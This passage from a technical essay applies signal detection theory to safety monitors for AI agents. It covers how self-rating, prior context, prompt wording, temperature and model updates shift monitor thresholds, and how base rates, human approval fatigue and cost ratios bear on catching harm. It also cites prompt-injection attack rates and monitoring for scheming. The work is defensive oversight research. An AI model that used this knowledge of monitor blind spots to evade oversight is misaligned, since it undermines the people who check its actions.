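Rating their own code shifted the models' criterion and also made them worse at separating faulty patches from working ones, because the scores of faulty patches rose more. The area under the ROC curve was 0.99 when the model rated its code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn as writing the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's code in the same formats, the area stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions could therefore choose a threshold that misses its target in use. The finding supports OpenAI's decision to give the review to a separate agent.

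Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that earlier work on a different item can make a model more lenient. Three open models checked mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so every reported error was a false alarm. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired another solution. The text of the current task was identical in every run.

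That exchange lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, for all three models under all five wordings of the question. Mazaheri and Mazaheri then added a second set of solutions that did contain errors, and found that the criterion had risen in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The rise was statistically clear in 13 of them, but there was no clear change in d' in any. An effect on d' had to be twice as large as one on c for their test to detect it, so a small gain in sensitivity remains possible.

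The leniency happened to help. In the main comparison, the share of faulty solutions that the models caught fell by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, and when the researchers examined 50 of one model's original false alarms, they judged 41 to be plainly wrong. The same shift would hurt a monitor that already missed too much. The models became more lenient without being asked to, and a monitor that keeps its previous reviews in its context might drift in the same way during a long session.

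### Instructions and answer formats

Telling a language model to be stricter or more lenient can move its threshold, but the effect is hard to predict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested such instructions before their main experiment. A strongly worded request for leniency cut one model's false-alarm rate by 13.9 points and another's by 4.1, but had no clear effect on a third, Qwen3.6-35B. A request for strictness raised Qwen3.6-35B's rate by 12.3 points, and just restating the original instruction raised it by 6.8. Two Gemma models hardly responded to any of the instructions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri left both out of the main experiment, so its results describe only models that respond to framing.

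Instructions can also reduce sensitivity. In Cacioli's study of trivia questions, a prompt that called for caution led two small models to refuse 8% and 11% of the questions. Their criteria barely moved, but they became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict can make it flag more. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models on 3,010 examples that paired bad behaviour with acceptable behaviour on the same task. The monitor either gave only a verdict or also had to quote evidence whenever it reported misbehaviour. For violations of safety rules and permissions, requiring evidence reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the requirement encourages monitors to read too much into suspicious-looking text that is easy to quote. Showing the monitors worked examples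 also tended to reduce misses but add many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not calculate d', so some of these changes may also involve sensitivity.

Auto mode's two stages differ only in their final instruction and in how much they reason. On Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second stage added, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. The criterion c therefore rose from about −0.07 to 0.85, and sensitivity d' from about 2.9 to 3.6. The instruction and the extra reasoning together seem to have moved the criterion a long way and improved sensitivity somewhat. The harmful set contained only 52 actions, so these values are rough.

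A prompt can also state how rare harm is or how serious each kind of mistake is, and either is a reason to move the model's threshold.

### Sampling temperature is not a threshold

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the most probable next word, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable words more often. Temperature might seem to work like a threshold because adjusting it changes the model's behaviour without retraining.

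Cacioli tested that idea with 168,000 answers from three small open models at seven temperatures. Changing the temperature moved the criterion, but it also changed the area under the ROC curve, which should have stayed the same if only the criterion had moved. For one version of Llama-3-8B, the area rose from 0.74 at the lowest temperature to 0.81 at the highest.

At high temperatures, the gap between the probabilities that the models gave to their right and wrong answers increased, even though the models had not learned anything and answered fewer questions correctly. For another version of Llama, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59% to 34%. In an experiment with people, a researcher can change the rewards for each response without changing the picture on the screen. Changing a model's temperature, however, changes both the criterion and the answer being judged.

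For a monitor that answers yes or no, raising the temperature mostly makes the answers more random. Suppose the model gives "block" a 30% probability for some action. At a temperature of zero it will never block the action, and at a temperature of one it will do so in about three runs out of ten. Raising the temperature would therefore produce some extra alarms on actions like this one, but it would also make the monitor miss some actions it would otherwise have blocked every time.

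### A new version of the model

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion in 44 open models. They studied when models act and did not test monitors, but they asked the models whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, which resembles a monitor's decision to approve an action.

A humidifier, for example, helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one. Dong and colleagues gave each situation a number v for its distance from normal, with zero as the goal. Each tool has a direction δ, either +1 or −1, and a strength μ from 1 to 3. A simple rule then computes how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

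ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

If the dry room is at −2 and the humidifier adds 2, the room reaches zero and ΔU is 2. If the wet room is at +3, the humidifier takes it to +5 and ΔU is −2. The right answer is yes whenever ΔU is above zero. Across 1,880 such questions, the researchers fitted a curve to how often each model said yes at each value of ΔU. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% measures the criterion. A positive criterion means the model approves less often than the rule warrants. The models responded mostly to whether an action helped or harmed, not to how much, so the sign of the criterion is more meaningful than its exact value.

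Larger models within a family generally had higher sensitivity, but size did not determine the criterion. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had criteria on opposite sides of neutral, +2.18 for the 2501 release and −1.10 for the later 2506 release. Their accuracies were similar, at 61% and 64%. Based on the published scores, the earlier release approved about 44% of the helpful actions and 22% of the others, while the later one approved about 76% and 48%. A developer who replaced the earlier release with the later one because their accuracies were similar would get a much more permissive judge.

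The criterion can also partly reflect a preference for answering yes or no, regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues repeated the questions in reverse, asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four of the 16 models they tested this way, including three from the Qwen3.5 family, tended to answer no to both versions. A monitor with this bias would block too much when asked "Is this action safe?" and too little when asked "Should this action be blocked?"

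The researchers also moved the criterion with activation steering. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to its yes and no answers, then shifted the activity slightly along it while the model ran. In one test, this raised the share of requests on which the 2501 release of Mistral-Small called a tool from 37% to 55%. Because they selected a steering strength that kept d' within 25% of its original value, the steering results alone are weak evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged. Results also varied by model. Of 16 models, 11 moved clearly toward acting, and only four passed both checks against other directions.

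The researchers got better evidence from a second step, in which they trained each of four models to imitate a steered version of itself. All four became more likely to act, though the change was clear in only three, and sensitivity did not change significantly. On six other benchmarks, every measured criterion moved in the same direction. The area under the ROC curve hardly changed where the researchers could calculate it. Accuracy tended to rise for models that had acted too rarely and fall for those that had acted too often.

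A model's starting criterion carried over to outside benchmarks much less well than its sensitivity did. Sensitivity on the tool questions had a correlation of about 0.7 with d' on three of four benchmarks. The criterion had almost no correlation with c on three of the four, and its correlation with c on the fourth depended on three models. Laukenmann and Calanchini found a similar pattern in people. A developer therefore has to measure the criterion on the monitor's own task.

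Rewriting a monitor's prompt, installing a new release of its model or adding tool results to its input can change its effective threshold, even if the setting in the code stays the same. Suppose a monitor rates every action from 0 to 10 and blocks those that score 7 or more. If one of these changes makes harmless and harmful actions both score a point lower, an action that used to score 7 will pass, which means the effective threshold has risen.

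## Rare harm: base rates and the share of alarms that are real

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the monitor's hit rate, its false-alarm rate, and the base rate, which is the share of the actions it checks that are harmful. When harm is rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

### From the hit rate to precision

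Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Call the base rate π. A share πH of all actions is harmful and triggers an alarm, and a share (1 − π)FA is harmless and triggers one anyway. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives a version of Bayes' rule:

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)FA]

On Anthropic's tests, auto mode's two stages together had a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose a monitor with those rates judges a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 83 of the harmful actions and raises about 4,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

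| Base rate | Real alarms per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 415,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The monitor's two rates are the same in every row. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions sees only the top row, and could easily conclude that almost every alarm will be real. Such a test set is fine for estimating the two rates, because each rate uses only one kind of action, but the precision it gives won't carry over to real use, where harm is rarer. Overall accuracy is also misleading. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this monitor judges 99.6% of actions correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.99%.

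Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds, which compare the number of harmful actions with the number of harmless ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by H/FA, whatever they were before. Here H/FA is about 208, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 48. An alarm with a 2% chance of being real is still informative, because the flagged action is about 200 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. Whether a 2% chance justifies a block depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful action compared with blocking a harmless one.

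When harm is this rare, improving the hit rate barely helps precision. When 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, a perfect hit rate would raise precision from 2.0% to 2.4%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 4.0%. For the same reason, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the false-alarm rate limits how useful a system for detecting computer break-ins can be, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor in the example could raise only one false alarm per 12,000 harmless actions, but it raises one per 250.

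Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss much more of the real harm. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width with a d' of 3.6, raising the threshold until half of the alarms are real would lower the hit rate from 83% to about 36%. That figure depends on the far tail of the curve, where real scores may not follow the theory.

A designer can also change which actions the monitor judges. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer. If one of the 10,000 is harmful and the sandbox rules send it to review, the base rate among reviewed actions is 1 in 720. Precision at the same two rates then rises from 2% to 22%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the harmless actions that go to review are probably harder to judge than routine ones.

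### How rare serious cases are

OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use gives some idea of how rare serious cases are. According to IT Brief UK, the company's monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI designed for cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

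If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. The base rate of moderate harm may differ, because some alerts may have been false and the monitor may have missed some cases. Even if every alert was false, at most about 0.005% of trajectories had a false alarm.

The absence of top-level alerts has a similar limit. When something happens in none of n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 20 million trajectories, that is about 1 in 7 million. Scheming itself could be more common than that if the monitor usually missed it. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, and others they had not reported. But employees can report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor might miss a well-hidden case.

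Anthropic has published figures on sessions that its safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026. A model re-graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The other flags were not necessarily mistakes, since the pipeline may have flagged those sessions for lesser harms.

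### How far people move their threshold

When harm is rare, a judge who wants to make as few errors as possible should demand more evidence. If the evidence follows two equal bell curves, the best criterion is

c* = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula puts the threshold where the evidence exactly offsets the odds against harm. At a base rate of 50%, c* is 0. The lower the judge's sensitivity, the further the criterion should move, because weak evidence rarely outweighs a strong base rate.

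In the 2002 shooter game, players had a d' of about 2.5, and their criteria for Black and White men differed by 0.27. By the formula, that gap would have been right if the odds of carrying a gun had been about twice as high for the Black men, but the odds were equal.

In later experiments, race helped predict whether a man was armed. In a study from the same 2007 paper as the newspaper experiment, Correll and colleagues had 92 students play two rounds. For one group, the first round contained 20 armed and 12 unarmed Black men, and 12 armed and 20 unarmed White men. A second group saw the reverse, and a third saw equal numbers. In the second round, everyone played the usual game, in which race and weapons were unrelated.

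After the first round, the students estimated how common each kind of man had been. The table gives the true and estimated link between race and guns, measured as the percentage of men who fitted the stereotype (armed Black men and unarmed White men) minus the percentage who did not. Its last column shows how much faster students responded in the second round to men who fitted the stereotype.

| First round | True link | Estimated link | Speed bias in the second round |
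|---|---|---|---|
| Black men more often armed | 25 | 13 | 31 ms |
| No difference | 0 | 2 | 20 ms |
| White men more often armed | −25 | 1 | 13 ms |

The students noticed about half of the link when it matched the stereotype and none of it when it contradicted the stereotype. They correctly estimated almost no link for the second round, but the bias in their speed still depended on what they had seen in the first round. They made errors on only 3% of decisions, and those errors showed no clear effect, so these results are evidence about speed, not about the criterion.

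In a follow-up with 75 students, playing the first-round games also changed how quickly they linked Black names with words such as "danger" and "weapon". Correll and colleagues conclude that the frequencies in the game had changed the association itself.

*Eliminating automatic racial bias* (Plant, Peruche and Butz, 2005) used a harder game, in which students made enough errors to estimate a criterion. Each picture showed a face with a gun or a harmless object on top of it, and players had 630 milliseconds to respond. When a face's race did not predict whether a gun appeared, the average error counts imply that the criterion was about 0.14 lower for Black faces in the first half of the session and 0.02 lower in the second half. The improvement remained a day later, although in Correll's experiment on practice the bias had returned after two days.

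In another experiment, 70% of the Black faces and 30% of the White faces were paired with a gun, and the bias did not fade. Plant and colleagues infer that practice alone does not remove bias, and that people also need to see that race does not predict who has a gun. They advise some caution because the result rests partly on failing to find a change among 60 students.

The error rates in that experiment again imply that the players' two criteria differed by about 0.14. But race now predicted who had a gun, and a difference of about 0.9 would have maximized accuracy. The players therefore made only about a seventh of the adjustment that the frequencies justified, although an adjustment of the same size was an unjustified bias when race was uninformative. Whether a criterion shift is too large or too small depends on the base rates.

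People also adjust too little when told the base rate. Miller and Kantner (2020), in *Not All People Are Cut Out for Strategic Criterion Shifting*, describe a study in which 95 people tried to recognize words and faces they had studied earlier. Before each block of the test, they learned whether 30% or 70% of the items would be old. Only one person reached the best criterion in both conditions of a test, and many did not shift their criterion at all. One participant who failed to shift made far more errors than another who had a much worse memory but shifted almost perfectly.

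Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, asked students to recognize computer-generated people who looked so alike that the evidence was nearly worthless (d' averaged 0.13). With base rates of 30% and 70%, the formula gives criteria of about 6.5 and −6.5, which in practice means always giving the more common answer and being right 70% of the time. The students' average criteria were 0.27 and −0.34, or 0.69 and −0.59 if they learned after each answer whether it was correct. Paying them for good decisions produced shifts no larger than stating the base rate did.

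Kantner and colleagues think that people keep relying on whatever evidence they have, even when they can tell it is poor. Layher, Dixit and Miller, in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (2020), add that how far a person shifts their criterion is a stable trait across different tests and over time. People who barely shifted still demanded very strong evidence before reporting high confidence, so they seem able but unwilling to use an extreme criterion. If a company tells its human reviewers that only one flagged action in 50 is harmful, some will probably adjust their criterion a great deal and others hardly at all.

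### Missing rare targets

A shift in threshold that is too small to maximize accuracy can still cause many misses. People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan, miss it more often when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes a simulation of baggage screening in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common.

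Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which about half of the images contained a target and searches in which only 1% to 30% did. The criterion was higher when targets were rare, by 1.80 on a scale where psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Few of the studies used base rates below 1%, the range that matters most for agent monitors.

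These misses are consistent with the evidence that people shift their criterion too little. If 2% of images contain a target, a searcher with a d' of 2 would be right most often with a criterion of 1.95, but would then miss 83% of the targets. Miss rates in the laboratory typically rise to only about 30% or 40%. People therefore shift less than they should to maximize accuracy, but still too much for airport screening, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

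The criterion rose more when people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept learning that there was nothing to find. Rarity has the opposite effect in some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, they start to include items that they would previously have left out. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem in workplaces, where feedback is often limited. A person who approves an agent's commands seldom learns which approvals were mistakes, so studies without feedback may be the better guide.

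The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes tests of seven remedies. Only one, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets. It also produced more false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic set up a similar situation for people who approve an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

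Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The decline could mean that testers had stopped reading the prompts, which would lower their sensitivity, or that they had started requiring more evidence before refusing one. We would need to know how often they refused harmless prompts to tell which, but Anthropic does not report that.

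The false-alarm rate matters because it affects which remedy might help. Suppose, for illustration, that testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, which is about how often ordinary Claude Code users refuse any prompt. Their early d', which measures how well they tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, would be 0.93. If they still refused 3% later on, d' would have fallen to 0.24, so they could hardly tell the two apart. If they refused only 0.5% later on, d' would be unchanged and the criterion would have risen by 0.69, meaning they had become less willing to refuse. Clearer or less frequent prompts might help if d' fell, but reminding testers that dangerous commands do occur might help more if the criterion rose.

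The people in the study missed most of the dangerous commands. But the study doesn't show that auto mode separates dangerous from harmless commands better than they do, because Anthropic does not give auto mode's false-alarm rate for these sessions either. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier tests makes it unlikely that it caught so many dangerous commands just by blocking a lot of commands.

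The 97% approval rate among ordinary users is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to object. They may look harder at plans because they more often find something to change.

### Telling a language model the base rate

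A designer can state the base rate in a monitor's prompt, but language models may respond to it too weakly or too strongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, with a prompt saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Laubrock tested each model before the training that turns it into an assistant (the base model) and after it (the post-trained model).

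Raising the probability of AI authorship from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal judge who trusted the prompt would therefore multiply the odds for every text by 16, which adds ln 16, or about 2.77, to the log odds.

| | Shift in log-odds | Factor by which the odds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 16 |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five of the six post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to 56,000 |
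| OLMo 3 Think, post-trained | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The base models shifted too little, as people tend to do, making 6% to 51% of the ideal shift. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too much, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9 on the logarithmic scale. The shift also depended on wording. In one post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the share of human texts before the share of AI texts.

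The stated base rate mainly affected the criterion. In the 14 comparisons where a model's answers varied enough for good measurement, the criterion shifted clearly in all 14 and d' in only three. Part of the overshoot arises because post-trained models generally give more extreme probabilities. Relative to how much each model's answers varied from text to text, the base models already responded considerably to the stated base rate, and post-training increased that response in five of the six families.

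Laubrock treats the ideal shift as a reference point, not a standard that every sensible judge must meet, since a judge may have reason to distrust a stated figure. The models were also small, many could barely do the task, and some rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A strong monitor that judges commands may handle base rates better. Still, the results are a reason to measure how a sentence such as "only one action in 10,000 is harmful" changes a monitor's scores before relying on it. The ideal shift for that sentence is 9.2 from even odds, and a model that overshot by as much as these did might stop raising alarms altogether.

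### Counting the base rate once

Designers can err by ignoring the base rate or by counting it twice. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a suspicious pattern is 1,000 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. The odds that an action with this pattern is harmful are 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%.

Ignoring the base rate is called base-rate neglect. A monitor calibrated for a test set in which half the actions are harmful would put the chance of harm at 99.9%. A designer who trusted that number would treat the action as almost certainly harmful, although ten out of eleven such actions are harmless.

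Counting the base rate twice leads to the opposite mistake. A designer might tell the model that harm is rare, which lowers its scores, and then raise the threshold for the same reason. Someone might also correct the scores of a classifier trained on real traffic, even though those scores already reflect how rare harm is. In the example, multiplying by the base rate a second time reduces the probability from 9% to 0.001%, and the monitor would miss an action that deserves attention.

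To avoid ignoring the base rate or counting it twice, a designer has to decide what the monitor's score means. If the score measures only the strength of the evidence, the threshold should account for the base rate. If the score estimates the probability of harm in real use, it already includes the base rate, and the threshold should depend only on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harm.

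A designer can also convert a test-set score into a real-world probability by multiplying its odds by the real odds of harm and dividing by the odds of harm in the test set. A score of 99.9% from a half-harmful set means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Multiplying by the real odds of harm, 1/9,999, gives about 0.1 to 1, which is the correct 9%. Doing this outside the model avoids the unpredictable effect of stating the base rate in the prompt. It works only if the original probabilities were right for the test set, which the designer has to check.

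### When a group's base rate is fair evidence

Base rates can differ between groups of actions, and the formula for c* shows how much extra suspicion a difference justifies. In the folder named "exploits", the 0.27 increase in every score would be right if the odds of harm were twice as high as elsewhere, and too small if they were ten times as high.

The base rate can also depend on which model the agent runs on. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test agents on 72 tasks in which the agent read content containing hostile instructions. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On these figures, if a monitor has detected that an agent just read hostile instructions, it should need much less evidence to block GPT-5.6 Sol than to block one of Anthropic's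 models.

The same difference can't be assumed to hold for all of the two agents' actions, because the figures describe what happens when an attack is present, and most files and web pages contain none. The figures also come from a test that one of the two competitors paid for, and it covered only particular tasks and software versions. The base rate has to come from the same kind of action that the monitor will check, and an update to the agent can make the rate obsolete.

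Base rates estimated from small samples can also mislead. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is normally harmful, and a new agent takes one harmful action in its first 1,000. Its observed rate is ten times the normal rate, but an ordinary agent would take at least one harmful action in 1,000 about 10% of the time. Until there is more data, the designer should use an estimate closer to the normal rate.

A group's base rate can help with prediction even when nobody knows why the groups differ. Among Anthropic's flagged sessions, the odds of serious, unrequested harm were about 2.7 times as high with manual approval as in auto mode. Someone deciding which flagged sessions to read first could use that difference without knowing whether auto mode prevented harm or its users did safer work. But if safer work explains the difference, the difference will disappear once everyone switches to auto mode.

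The group must also add information about risk that the score does not already contain. If one agent is riskier only because it deletes files more often, and the monitor already scores deletions higher, lowering the threshold for that agent counts the same fact twice.

Treating a man as more dangerous because of his race is unfair even if the statistics are correct, because it makes him suffer for what others have done. An agent model is not owed equal treatment in the same way, but its users have an interest in not losing work to false alarms, and most of them will have done nothing risky.

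A designer should estimate an agent's base rate of harm by checking a random sample of its actions, including those that raised no alarm, and counting the confirmed harm, rather than by counting alarms. If the monitor uses a lower threshold for one agent, it will raise more alarms on that agent even when the agent's actions are no more harmful than any other's. Those alarms would then seem to justify the lower threshold.

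## Turning costs into a threshold

A 2% chance that a command will delete a company's customer records is a good reason to block it, but the same chance of deleting a spare log file is not, because losing the log file would cost much less. A short calculation turns such costs into a threshold.

### The probability cutoff

Suppose an action is harmful with probability p. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so blocking has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Letting it run is a mistake with probability p, so that has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper whenever p is above

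probability cutoff = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%, and if a miss costs 1,000 times as much, it is about 0.1%. Only the ratio matters, so a designer can measure both costs in minutes or in dollars. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

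Each cost is the difference in value between the wrong and the right decision in the same situation. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who drives if it looks like rain and cycles otherwise. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and its cost is what the commuter would have gained by cycling.

The cutoff also determines when low precision is acceptable. In the earlier example, where 1 action in 10,000 was harmful, the monitor raised about 48 false alarms for every real one. Blocking on those alarms is still better than ignoring them all if a miss is more than 48 times as bad as a false alarm.

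### From the cutoff to the criterion

The cutoff applies to a probability. For a monitor whose score measures only the strength of the evidence, the same rule gives a criterion.

Measure scores from the midpoint between the two humps, so that the harmless hump is centred at −d'/2 and the harmful one at d'/2. At a score of x, the harmful hump is e^(d'x) times as high as the harmless one. Multiplying this by the odds of harm, π/(1 − π), gives the odds that an action with that score is harmful. An alarm becomes worthwhile when those odds reach the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which happens when e^(d'x) reaches

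β = [(1 − π)/π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c = ln(β) / d'

So β is the odds against harm multiplied by the cost ratio. With equal costs, the formula reduces to the one for c* in the discussion of base rates. If harm becomes ten times as rare but ten times as costly to miss, the two changes cancel out and the threshold should stay the same.

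### The payoffs in the shooter game

In the 2002 shooter game, players won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for holding fire on an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. A false alarm therefore scored 25 points less than the right decision, and a miss scored 50 less. To maximize points, a player should have shot whenever the chance of a gun was above 25/(25 + 50), or one in three.

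Half of the men were armed, so the odds against a gun were 1, and the points for each outcome made β 0.5. At a d' of 2.47, the best criterion is ln(0.5)/2.47, or about −0.28. Correll and colleagues noted that the points favoured shooting. Always shooting would average −5 points per trial, against −17.5 for never shooting.

The best criterion was the same for Black and White men, because race did not predict who had a gun. Players set a criterion close to the best one for Black men (−0.24) but too high for White men (0.03). At their average error rates, they would have earned about 144 of a possible 300 points from pictures of Black men and 117 from those of White men. A player who wanted more points should have lowered the criterion for White men too, so the higher score for Black men does not justify the difference in treatment.

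The result also depends on whose costs the points represent. Correll and colleagues wanted the points to weakly reflect the situation of an officer, who would see shooting an innocent person as a terrible mistake but would presumably be more strongly motivated to avoid being killed. If shooting an unarmed man had instead lost players twice as many points as failing to shoot an armed one, β would have been 2 and the best criterion 0.28. By that standard, the players were too ready to shoot everyone, especially Black men.

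### Thresholds for a monitor

Auto mode's two stages had a d' of about 3.6 on Anthropic's tests. The table shows the best threshold for a monitor with that sensitivity when 1 action in 10,000 is harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability cutoff | Best c | Harm caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.56 | 22% | 0.0007% | 7 |
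| 100 | 1% | 1.28 | 70% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.64 | 88% | 0.7% | about 7,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 96% | 3.6% | about 36,000 |

The designer doesn't need to know the cost ratio exactly. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, assuming 500 or 2,000 raises the total cost only 6% to 8% above the minimum. But assuming 100 when the true ratio is 1,000 raises it by nearly 60%, and assuming 1,000 when the true ratio is 100 roughly doubles it.

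If the base rate is known, the formula can also be used in reverse to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a given threshold. Auto mode's criterion on the same tests was about 0.85, which corresponds to a β of about 21. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, that threshold is right when a miss is about 470 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it is right when a miss is about 47 times as bad. These ratios are rough, and Anthropic may never have considered one.

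These figures again assume bell curves of equal width. If harmful scores spread more widely than harmless ones, the harmful curve is higher at both ends of the scale, so very low scores are also evidence of harm and a single threshold is no longer the best rule. Versions of the theory exist for unequal spreads, and *Combining unequal variance signal detection theory with the health belief model* uses one to help tinnitus patients and their clinicians choose a treatment.

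A few odd harmless actions can cause a bigger problem. Suppose the monitor gives 1 harmless action in 500 the same scores as harmful ones, perhaps because the action is part of a legitimate security test. At a c of 1.28, the false-alarm rate would be 0.24% instead of 0.1%. An action's probability of being harmful would never exceed about 5%, however high its score, because these odd actions would outnumber harmful ones by about 20 to 1 at every score. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm would be worth raising only when the probability of harm was above 9%, which no action would reach. The bell-curve formula would instead give a c of 1.92 and predict that the monitor would catch 45% of harmful actions. The error is largest for high thresholds, which depend on the far tail of the harmless scores, where testers have the fewest examples.

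### When the costs are in the prompt

A designer could put the costs in a language model's prompt and leave the calculation to the model. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on code review, where a model accepts or rejects a patch, which is a proposed change to a codebase. Rejecting a good patch is a false alarm, and accepting a bad one is a miss.

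The experiment used 720 patches for 360 problems in public Python projects. For each problem, one patch had passed the project's tests and one had failed. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex. Each reviewer saw the problem, the patch, the surrounding code and a card reading "warning" or "clear", based on another model's assessment. It then stated the probability that the patch would fail and made a decision.

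In the main comparison, each reviewer judged 400 patches under two otherwise identical prompts. One prompt gave accepting a failing patch and rejecting a working one a cost of 1 each, and stated the cutoff of 50%. The other raised the cost of accepting a failing patch to 10 and stated the cutoff of about 9.1%. The costs carry no information about whether a patch works, so the reviewers' stated probabilities should have stayed the same, but they moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

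The table shows the average loss per problem when the loss for accepting a failing patch is 10. Rejecting both patches always gives a loss of 1, because one of them is good.

| Reviewer | Average change in stated probability | Loss from the reviewer's own decisions | Loss from applying the 9.1% cutoff to its 10:1 probabilities | Loss from applying the same cutoff to its equal-cost probabilities |
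|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 points | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 13.6 points | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 16.9 points | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 points | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

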